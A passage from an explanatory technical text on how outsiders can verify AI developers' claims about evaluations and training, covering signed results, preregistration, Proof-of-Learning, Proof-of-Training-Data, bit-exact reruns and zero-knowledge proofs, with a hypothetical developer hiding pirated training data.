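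For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They measured the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the times, so they have not yet shown a complete proof for a real model. Their method also works on a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, and its commitment is not an ordinary file digest, so a customer could not simply compare it with the digests in Osier's `model.sig`.

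Loss and multiple-choice answers suit these methods best. In a programming test, the evaluator has to run the code the model writes. If the developer wants to keep that code private, the proof must also cover running it, which South and colleagues expect to be much harder. They also point out that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### An outside evaluator signs under its own name

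In the simplest method, which needs no enclave or proof, a testing laboratory receives Osier's files, hashes them, runs the test, and signs a record like the one above with its own key. The customer relies on the laboratory's competence and independence.

No laboratory or evaluator appears to have tied its published results to a checkpoint digest in this way in 2025 or 2026. Hugging Face comes closest. Its *Hub documentation* describes a small evaluation results file kept beside the model. The file must give the benchmark, task and score, and may include a digest for the test set version, a date, notes and a verification token. The listed fields include no digest of the weights, so if Osier replaces the weights after the test, a reader has to use dates and the repository's history to work out which version was tested.

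A result with a valid token gets a "verified" badge, which Hugging Face says means that the test ran on its own job service with Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool. Earlier, a Hugging Face bot added such tokens to results from the company's automatic evaluator. A third party therefore vouches for the run, which is not the case for most published scores. Duddu and colleagues object that a service like this can certify only the measures it can compute, and that developers have to send it their models.

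The word "verified" can also mean much less. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, a guide for people who submit results to the Evaluation Cards website, explains that an organisation can get the mark by sending data through its own Hugging Face account. Like an ordinary signature, the mark shows only where the numbers came from, so Osier could get it for a score it had invented.

Like customers, evaluators who test a model through an API have no model files to hash. They can sign a statement that lists the answers they received, the model name they queried, and the dates. To add a digest of the files, they would have to rely on the developer, an enclave that serves the model, or a zero-knowledge proof.

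### When a result expires

A signed score stays true of the files it names, but developers keep changing their models and prefer not to repeat every test each time. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when an old result can stand in for a new one. All six of these conditions must hold:

1. The signature comes from someone whom the company's policy authorises to sign this kind of test.
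2. The test's rules have not changed, including its listed inputs, authorised signers and maximum age.
3. The intended use, deployment setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every input listed for the test has the same digest in the new release as in the old record.
5. The record is not too old. If the test ran at time $t_{\text{exec}}$ and its maximum age is $\tau$, the record expires after $t_{\text{exec}}+\tau$.
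6. The model passed.

If Osier fine-tunes its model, the digest of the weights changes, so the fourth condition fails and Osier has to repeat the test. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) also invalidates the record, but only if the policy lists the system prompt as an input.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that checks these conditions and tested it with nine manipulations or faults, of which it blocked eight. A gate that only verified signatures blocked three, and one that trusted the company's planning software blocked one. In one scenario, the team that built the model signed its own pass on a robustness test. Both weaker gates accepted this, but the full gate rejected it because the policy did not authorise that team to sign. The full gate failed only when a test depended on something nobody had listed.

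Researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that repeats a stage of work only if one of its listed inputs has changed. They wanted to find out how often it reuses out-of-date results. Reusing old results avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of commits the tool reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The problem was most common in evaluation stages, where 4.9% of reused results were out of date, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

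Many of these changes were harmless. In a manual check of 40 cases, 36 involved a real unlisted input, but only 14 changes could plausibly have altered the result. One serious case came from the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which uses a model to value homes. In January 2024 a programmer corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum. The project had not listed the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation results.

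Automatically listing the code that each stage imports reduced the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages to rerun rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Developers could apply the same idea to evaluation records by having software record every file a test reads.

The percentages may not apply to large AI companies, because many of the projects are coursework or personal work, and a commit is not the same as a release. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 suspect cases, but only three gave a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of those. More importantly for Osier, they assume that an authorised signer honestly reports what it measured. If the policy authorises only Osier's own staff, outsiders gain as little from the gate as they do from a training platform that Osier runs itself.

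### Results that nobody publishes

A signature on the mathematics score, no matter who signs it, provides no information about the malware result that Osier withheld. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a similar example, in which a team runs three studies and publishes only the favourable one.

Selection can also distort the result of a single test. Suppose Osier-1 averages 71% on a mathematics test, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. If Osier runs the test ten times in an enclave and publishes only the best run, the expected score is about 74%, even though the hardware signature is valid and every field in the record is true.

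Scientists can preregister a study by publishing its plan before the study begins. *Rigor in AI* (2025) explains that this discourages researchers from inventing a hypothesis to fit their results or presenting only the positive ones. Two reporting guides for AI evaluation now cover preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to report what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* includes a checklist item on whether the people who built a test first published a timestamped plan for it.

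A transparency log could hold evaluation plans. In March, Osier might register six tests with the settings, number of runs and pass mark for each, and promise the results by May. If only five results appear, customers can ask about the sixth. If Osier didn't want to reveal the details of a malware test, it could register a separate digest for each plan and send the plans to an outside evaluator. Customers could still count the entries and notice if one had no result.

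Plans sometimes change for good reasons, so the log also needs a place to explain the changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework and lists where the final analysis departed from it. But Osier could use a list like this to explain away a bad result. *Rigor in AI* also notes that researchers normally preregister tests of a hypothesis but not exploratory work. Much of the search for dangerous behaviour in a model is exploratory, and a plan can't list in advance what testers will find by chance.

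The log's timestamp shows only when Osier registered a plan, so Osier could try the malware test privately in February and leave it out of the March plan. To prevent such private trials, an outside evaluator has to choose the tests and keep the questions secret until Osier has committed to its weights, as in the procedure of Liang and colleagues. Osier could still practise on similar questions.

The evaluator then has to be free to publish a bad result, which is doubtful if Osier is paying for the test and has a contractual veto over publication. An enclave that publishes automatically only partly solves this, because whoever controls the machine's network connection could stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. If the enclave had to register each run before it received the questions, a blocked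 result would at least leave an unfinished entry, although Osier could blame a crash.

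## Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data: a verifier checks saved checkpoints

With every training record so far, the verifier has had to trust the signer, whether Osier, Fernhill or a processor. Osier could instead keep its intermediate checkpoints and let someone else repeat parts of the run. A full repeat would cost too much and might not give the same weights, as Aguirre and Millet objected. Proof-of-Learning tries to avoid both problems by repeating only short stretches and accepting weights that are close enough to the saved ones.

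*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes two uses for its method, which are settling who owns a model after a theft and checking the work of outside machines that carry out part of someone's training. In both cases, the cheater wants credit for computation they never did. Osier did train its model but wants to hide what it trained on, which is harder to check.

### What Osier saves and what the verifier repeats

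In each training step, the model processes a small batch of examples. The program works out how the error would change if each weight changed, which gives the gradient $\nabla L$, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

To produce a proof, Osier does some extra bookkeeping during training:

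1. It starts from random weights, or from weights that have a proof of their own.
2. At each step it records which examples were in the batch, a digest of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. It saves the weights every $k$ steps.
4. At the end it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.

The verifier first runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they look like random draws of the kind Osier declared. It then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each epoch. For each of these it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded batches and settings, and gets its own result $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the stretch if

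$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a threshold fixed beforehand.

Take a model with only two weights. Osier's saved checkpoint is (1.0000, 2.0000), the learning rate is 0.1 and the verifier computes a gradient of (2, −1), so one step leads to (0.8000, 2.1000). Osier's next checkpoint is (0.8003, 2.0996). The distance is

$$\sqrt{0.0003^2 + 0.0004^2} = 0.0005,$$

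and with a threshold of 0.05 the verifier accepts. If Osier had invented the checkpoint (0.7000, 2.2000), the distance would be 0.14 and the verifier would reject it.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes because changes in honest training are usually small, whereas a forged record is likely to contain a large jump somewhere. When they tested a record that joined two unrelated runs, the jump at the join was much larger than any honest step, and checking one step per epoch was enough to find it. The test of whether the starting weights look random detected training after an average of seven steps for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and one step for the larger ResNet-50.

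### Why the weights never match exactly

The verifier needs a threshold because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1000 first, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

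A GPU splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs combine the partial sums in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

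Even random numbers can differ between types of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a test on five types using the same seed, the number that starts a random generator. All five produced identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older model gave a different result from the rest.

Each difference is tiny, but every step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues trained both classifiers for 78,000 steps and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same batches. The table gives the largest error as a share of the distance between two models that someone trained independently from different starting weights:

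| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole run therefore produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, although repeated single steps matched closely. The deterministic mode, which is supposed to make a program give identical results each time, helped only ResNet-20. It also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

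The threshold has to be larger than the honest error over $k$ steps and much smaller than the distance between independent models. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post by the same researchers, sets it at about a hundredth of that distance. The right value depends on the hardware, the model and the training settings, so somebody has to calibrate it for each case. A dishonest change that moves the weights by less than the threshold also passes.

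### Accepted proofs without the training

The abstract of *Proof-of-Learning* claims that forging a proof takes at least as much work as honest training. Jia and colleagues supported this with a theoretical argument and tests of the forgeries they could think of. They could not prove the central step of the argument and stated it as a conjecture.

Within about two years of *Proof-of-Learning*, several papers had shown how to produce records that the verifier accepts without carrying out the claimed training. All seven people who wrote *Proof-of-Learning* helped write one of these critiques in 2022. One of them, Nicolas Papernot, also co-wrote a 2023 paper that *OVIG* (2026), a newer proposal for checking training, cites under the title "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think". *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) says that forging the records takes less work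 than honest training, which the original claim had ruled out.

A failed check is still evidence against a developer, because an honest stretch of training should stay within a well-chosen threshold, but a passed check no longer shows that anybody did the training. Even if the original claim had held, it would have been of limited use against Osier, because it covered only forgers who want to save computation. Osier has already paid for its GPUs and might be willing to spend more to remove the pirated books from the record.

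### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem. The verifier should be able to tell which data produced a model, even if the developer spends any realistic amount of computation trying to deceive it. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

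Their first addition takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Osier hashes each of its documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, joins the digests, adds a short number $r$ of its own choice, and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big).$$

A public program turns the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the training documents. The number $r$ lets Osier run several experiments on the same data. If Osier later deletes a document from the list, or changes a single letter in one, the seed changes and so does the whole order. The saved checkpoints still fit the old order, and the verifier can test statistically whether they fit the claimed order any better than a random one.

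That test depends on a second idea, which is that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues define memorisation in terms of the loss, the model's prediction error:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d.$$

Suppose the verifier wants to know whether Osier really used the documents it lists for the fifth stretch of training. It might find these average losses (the numbers are invented):

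| Checkpoint | Unseen documents | Documents listed for stretch 5 | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 3.18 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 3.16 | 3.12 | 0.04 |

Memorisation jumps at checkpoint 5 and then fades, as expected if the model was trained on these documents between checkpoints 4 and 5. An invented checkpoint would not show this pattern. Running the model on a sample of documents takes much less compute than repeating the training, so the verifier can test every interval between checkpoints.

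The verifier can use the same idea to limit how many listed documents Osier could have skipped. It measures how much memorisation of each document rose during the stretch, then sets a threshold that 10% of unseen documents fall below. Skipped documents behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold too. If only 2% of the listed documents do, Osier can have skipped at most 20% of the list, because skipping more would have put more than 2% below the threshold.

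### What the checks caught in 2023

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The memorisation pattern appeared in all of them and became clearer in larger models. They then simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

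- They joined two different runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the model's memory of earlier documents broke off there.
- They invented intermediate checkpoints that made the loss curve look perfectly normal. The expected memorisation was missing, even when the verifier tested only 1% of the data.
- They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed documents in a stretch. The limit described above separated even the 5% case from honest training. Since it is only an upper limit, the verifier would use it to decide which stretches to retrain.
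- They secretly added 50% more web text to one stretch, or 5% more text from a different source, the code site GitHub. The memorisation test noticed neither, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. But the weights moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and the verifier could confirm the problem by retraining it.

With samples of 1%, the new tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. That figure excludes retraining, which Choi and colleagues still need to make the final decision on any suspicious stretch of training.

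The main gap is that the tests cannot detect a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches of training. Choi and colleagues also conclude that their method cannot yet find copyright violations or hidden backdoors (planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). Memorisation also seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Choi and colleagues present the protocol as an opening proposal without a security proof, and they expect others to attack it.

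The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the developer cannot hash those attempts before the model generates them. In 2023 this excluded a fairly small part of training. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily, so a proof that covers only the earlier training leaves out a large part of what shaped a current model's behavior.

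### The state of the problem in 2025

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, reviewed the existing schemes. They judged that other researchers had broken the schemes that rely on retraining and that nobody had fixed the weakness. They also broke an alternative scheme that used only checkpoint statistics and had not been broken before.

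They blame the habit of designing each scheme around the attacks known at the time. They start instead from a formal description of what a forger can and cannot do, and derive from it that nobody should be able to recover good training data from a forged record. Without seeing the real data, the verifier constructs artificial examples that would move the weights along the recorded path, trains fresh models on them, and measures the models' accuracy. If several parties claim the same model, the party whose record leads to the most accurate models wins.

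The scheme resisted every attack tried on it, including those that had broken earlier schemes, but the earlier schemes had also looked secure when they came out. It doesn't help with the dispute over Osier-1, because nobody doubts that Osier trained the model, and a record of training on pirated books would presumably also yield excellent artificial examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also use reruns, to let scientists check one another's models. The trainer first publishes a full plan for the run. After each epoch, the trainer puts a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints on a public ledger. The verifier waits until the root is published before randomly choosing which stretches of training to repeat. The ledger also keeps rejected attempts, so a scientist cannot retry in secret. Before the rerun, software compares the run's gradient statistics with those of a reference model that the verifier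 trained. This comparison missed fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics, and only repeating the computation exposed them.

They tested models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than an ordinary language model. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mainly because of the reference model. A university laboratory could do that for a small network, but for Osier-1 it would mean another run on 512 GPUs for at least two months.

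### Reruns that match bit for bit

Much of the trouble comes from the threshold, because a forged checkpoint can pass if its differences stay within it. If two machines could produce exactly the same weights, the verifier could compare digests and reject any difference. The only remaining problem would be the compute needed to repeat the run.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports replicating training runs between every pair of three NVIDIA GPU types (the Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti and A40). *Verde* (2025) introduces RepOps, a library that rewrites common machine learning operations so that every machine adds numbers in the same order.

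Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it to train a complete language model, OPEN-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters. The model trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs, in just under 28 days of active training. Donaghy and colleagues published all the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digest of the model's state after every step. An auditor replays a step on one machine, doing the work of the 48 GPUs in a fixed sequence, and compares the resulting digest with the published one. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers. A single seed determines the random choices and keeps the documents in the same order regardless of how many GPUs share the work.

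The training run had 80,957 steps. Each took the cluster about 28 seconds, so one H100 would need about 22 minutes for a step and more than three and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. Their claim that the published digests prove the model's history holds only once volunteers have checked every step, because the few documents needed for a backdoor could all be in a single step. They describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors may have to rely on Gensyn's software to check the company's model.

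Donaghy and colleagues say exact training takes about five times as long as training with well-optimised ordinary software, not counting the time to compute the digests. With digests switched on, as in the real run, the ordinary software was nearly seven times as fast (1,136,000 tokens per second against 169,400). They plan to move the hashing onto the GPU, which they expect to remove most of the extra delay. Partly because exact training was slow, they trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

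Two other projects from 2026 suggest that exact reproduction may become easier. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the developer's training unchanged and puts the work on the auditor. It uses systematic tests to determine how NVIDIA's GPUs round and in which order they add, and then reproduces their matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. The tests covered three generations of GPUs, but not the newer Blackwell. CPUs are also far slower than GPUs, so an auditor could realistically repeat only small parts of a large run this way.

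*CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training with 4-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even if the developer divides the work differently between machines. It was often faster than training with 16-bit numbers. Because 4-bit arithmetic is itself faster, this comparison does not show how much the exactness slows training, but the slowdown is evidently much smaller than Gensyn's.

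### What the verifier has to see

All of these reruns need the developer's data, weights and code, at least for the parts that the verifier repeats. Jia and colleagues allow a developer with private data to publish only digests at first and to reveal examples when the verifier asks for them. The share of the dataset that the verifier then sees is, on average,

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E},$$

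where $E$ is the number of epochs, $S$ the number of steps in each, and $Q$ the number of stretches of $k$ steps that the verifier repeats per epoch. In their own set-up, with 200 epochs of 390 steps, checking a single step per epoch would reveal 40% of the data. Language models usually make about one pass through their data, and in that case the verifier sees only the share it repeats.

Each OPEN-1B checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, including the running averages that the training program keeps for every weight, and the full set takes up about 13 terabytes. Stored the same way, a model with a trillion parameters would need 10 terabytes per checkpoint. The verifier also needs GPUs, since repeating just 1% of Osier's run would take about 4,900 GPU-hours. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all developers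 combined.

Honest developers have good reasons to refuse. A thief who obtains the final checkpoint has the finished model, and the order and mixture of the training data are trade secrets. Chang and colleagues add that privacy law may forbid a developer from sharing personal data even with an honest verifier. Osier also refuses because its data include stolen books, but a verifier can't infer this from the refusal.

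Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier keeps secrets, and leave protecting the data from the verifier to later work. They suggest that the developer could hand over digests and supply the full files only on a secure cluster during the check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in which customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model repeat blocks of the training inside an enclave and accept results within a rounding tolerance. Cryptographic proofs would hide the data and weights altogether, but would take much more computation.

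### What a rerun would reveal about Osier-1

Suppose Osier agrees to all this and hands over a transcript that lists only the web text and code. At about four characters per token, the 400,000 omitted books come to some 50 billion tokens, more than twice the declared corpus if Osier's documents are about as long as those in OPEN-1B. Osier would have had to spread the books over most of the run, so repeating almost any stretch with the declared batches should give a result far from Osier's next checkpoint. A single pirated novel could easily pass a check that tolerates small differences, but a bit-for-bit replay would reveal it if someone replays a step that trained on it.

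Hiding the books inside the declared "web-text" worked on Fernhill's platform and in the enclave, but it is risky here. Although the rerun would match, the verifier now has the documents and can search them for books.

An earlier training stage left out of the transcript is also hard to hide. If Osier started from another developer's weights, those weights would fail Proof-of-Learning's randomness test and, under Proof-of-Training-Data, wouldn't match the weights generated from the seed. The verifier then compares the last checkpoint with the digest of the released model. This reveals whether an outsider has swapped the file, as an ordinary signature would, and whether Osier trained the model further after the transcript ends.

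The transcript contains no test results, so it cannot show that Osier measured its 71% on an earlier checkpoint or withheld the malware result. But a verifier with the weights can run the mathematics test on the released and earlier checkpoints, and can also run its own malware test.

All of this applies only to the run that Osier chose to show, and it assumes that the transcript is not a forgery of the kind that has fooled earlier checks. As with the enclave's record, Osier could still serve a different model through its API.

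## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and the need for an outside witness

A rerun works only if the developer shows a verifier its data and weights, and most developers would refuse. Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the need for this disclosure, since they can establish a test score without revealing the model. Engineers have built them for fine-tuning models with up to 13 billion parameters, and a proposal from June 2026 describes how they could cover the pre-training of much larger models.

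### What a proof of one training step hides

A test only runs the model forwards. A training step also works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient and then changes the weights, so the proof has to cover much more. Osier publishes the Merkle root of its dataset $D$, the learning rate $\eta$, and the digests $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$ of the weights before and after the step. The proof establishes that Osier knows weights $W_t$ and a batch of examples $B_t$ such that

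$$H(W_t)=h_t, \qquad B_t \subseteq D, \qquad H\big(W_t-\eta\,\nabla L(W_t;B_t)\big)=h_{t+1}.$$

The verifier learns nothing else about the weights, the examples or the gradient. Each step starts from the digest the previous step produced, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model.

In any step it has to prove, Osier can't use a document from outside the committed dataset, skip the training or copy in finished weights. But the secrecy also protects Osier if it has mixed the pirated books into its "web-text". A verifier who receives only a zero-knowledge proof can't search the documents, as one who reruns the training could, and the proof passes because the books are in $D$.

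Existing proof systems also need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas GPUs round their results. The developer therefore first converts the model to a whole-number approximation, and the proof covers the approximate calculation. For functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a fixed public table.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

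In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built proofs for fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. They later renamed the system VeriLoRA. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, two thin matrices that are each 8 numbers wide (their "rank") contain only 65,536 numbers. The proof still has to cover the forward and backward calculations through the whole model, but it covers far fewer updates.

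Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU. For OPT-13B, the slowest, proving one training step on a single example took 249 seconds. Committing to the intermediate values took another 554 seconds and produced 233 megabytes of data. Verification took 3.7 seconds.

If Osier-1 were this size, proving its fine-tuning on 80,000 conversations would take one such GPU about two years. Osier could divide the work among many GPUs, because it can prove separate steps at the same time once it has saved the adapters from each step.

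Proving that a training run was computed correctly is of limited use if nobody knows what data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) therefore binds its proofs to a manifest, a file that lists the data sources, permitted licences, training settings and any limits on categories of data. Each bottom-level digest in the paper's Merkle tree covers an example together with its source, licence and preprocessing program. The trainer can publish the digests of the dataset, starting weights and manifest before training begins.

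Suppose the manifest allows at most 5,000 medical examples per epoch. If $e_t$ marks the examples used in step $t$, and the matrix $M$ assigns each example to its categories, the proof shows that

$$\sum_{t \in \text{epoch}} M e_t \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ lists the limits. The trainer can also choose how much to reveal about the batches. If it publishes the random seed, anyone can work out which examples each batch contained. If it keeps the selection private, outsiders can confirm only that the examples came from the committed dataset and stayed within the limits.

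Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step for adapters of rank 8 and 16. Their software combines the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples, so a single pass in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps and would need roughly 15 to 27 hours of proving. The approximations raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2–3%. The abstract doesn't give the size of the base model, so these times aren't directly comparable with those for OPT-13B.

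The trainer also writes the licence labels, so the proof would pass even if Osier labelled the pirated books "licensed".

Pre-training is much harder to prove than fine-tuning because it changes all the weights and takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They instead prove an evaluation of the finished checkpoint, which takes the same amount of computation however many steps the training took.

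### A proposal for pre-training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the high cost comes from the way existing systems work. They would let the GPUs train in their usual number formats, record digests along the way, and prove only the parts that an auditor selects at random. For Osier, the procedure would look like this:

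1. Osier writes a private specification of one training step, covering the model's layers, the number formats, the order of the data and the traffic between machines. It then publishes $H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(D) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$, where $R$ is a Merkle root and $W_0$ are the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. Osier runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to code that actually runs.
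3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and Osier publishes the digests in a chain. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash the data that the machines exchange.
4. Osier stores the weights from recent steps so that it can repeat them.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes the record, and only then reveals which steps, layers and numbers to check. A commitment made before training prevents the auditor from changing the selection, and Osier can't see it in time to prepare.
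6. Osier repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results match the published digests.

For example, suppose a layer receives the numbers (2, 3) and multiplies them by the weights (4, −1). The output is 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5, which the machine sends to another machine. The final proof shows that 2 and 3 belong to the committed input, 4 and −1 to the committed weights, and 5 to the committed output. It also shows that the arithmetic is correct, including the GPU's rounding, and that the 5 was part of the message that the tap hashed. The auditor sees none of these five numbers.

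One layer of a large model produces tens of millions of such outputs, so the auditor samples them. If 1% of the outputs from one matrix are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 misses every error is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

For exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm is faster. To check that $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. With rounded numbers, the two results can differ slightly even when the GPU has made no mistake. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope for a version that tolerates rounding, which they think could reduce the main computational burden of proving by a factor of ten to a hundred.

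### The estimated cost

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate its cost for a $100 million training run of a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give identical results on every run | $1.6–8.2 million | A test on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimated from early measurements |
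| Storing the weights from 100 steps | About $50,000 a year | 810 gigabytes per step, or 81 terabytes |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | About $326,000 | An assumed mix of small and large checks |

The total is roughly 2–10% of the training budget. They contrast this with an overhead of about 500,000 times, a figure they attribute to a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues on verifying international AI agreements.

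The estimate depends on proving only a small sample of the steps. A proof of one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of the run would cost $1.4 billion, or fourteen times the training budget. The estimate assumes proofs of ten complete steps, along with smaller checks that cover a single operation, a single layer or a few layers.

The evidence for the largest item in the table is also limited. In the test, making the results repeatable added 1.6% to training time for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens. Developers often also split each layer of a large model across several GPUs in one machine, where the available repeatable settings cut the speed of an important exchange between GPUs by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to solve this, but they haven't tested it on a full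 training run.

They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. Their list of thirteen open problems includes the central piece of cryptography, a proof of the backward calculation in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof even for a language model with a million parameters, and they acknowledge that they would have to redesign the system if this part failed.

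The proposal leaves out several things that developers now commonly do:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The model chooses the sub-networks as it runs, so Osier can't specify the calculation in advance.
- **Reinforcement learning.** As with Proof-of-Training-Data, Osier can't commit to the model's own attempts in advance.
- **Training across several data centres.** Different companies may control the links between them, and the auditor would have to observe all of those links.

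Each of these would need an extension, but a proof of dense pre-training (in which every token uses the whole network) would still be useful as the start of a later model's history.

### A consistent record of a run that never happened

Without the taps, everything the auditor receives comes from Osier, including the dataset commitment, the digests and the answers to challenges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could then fabricate commitments that agree with one another but describe "phantom computations".

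Suppose Osier declares a 40-day run on 512 GPUs with its licensed data. It computes the digests for that run in advance on other machines and publishes them day by day while the 512 GPUs train a model on the pirated books. Osier passes all of the auditor's challenges because it has the correct numbers for the calculation it described, and nothing in the record shows what the declared cluster was doing.

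More cryptography does not fix this, because a proof can show that certain weights follow from certain data but cannot be used to observe the machines in Osier's data centre. Someone or something outside Osier's control has to observe them.

The argument is weaker for a model that users can download. If Osier proved every step and the last digest matched the released weights, those weights could have come from the committed dataset, whatever else Osier had trained. An outside witness matters most when the proof covers only a sample of steps, when users can reach the model only through an API, or when the developer has promised not to do certain training runs.

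One such promise is a limit on computing power, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose as their first application. If Osier declares 100,000 steps but trains for 120,000, a tap records too many exchanges between the machines, and the auditor only has to compare the two counts. If Osier trains a model with wider layers than it declared, the weights don't fit the shape in the specification, and a single check can reveal the mismatch.

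### Network taps, network cards and chip logs

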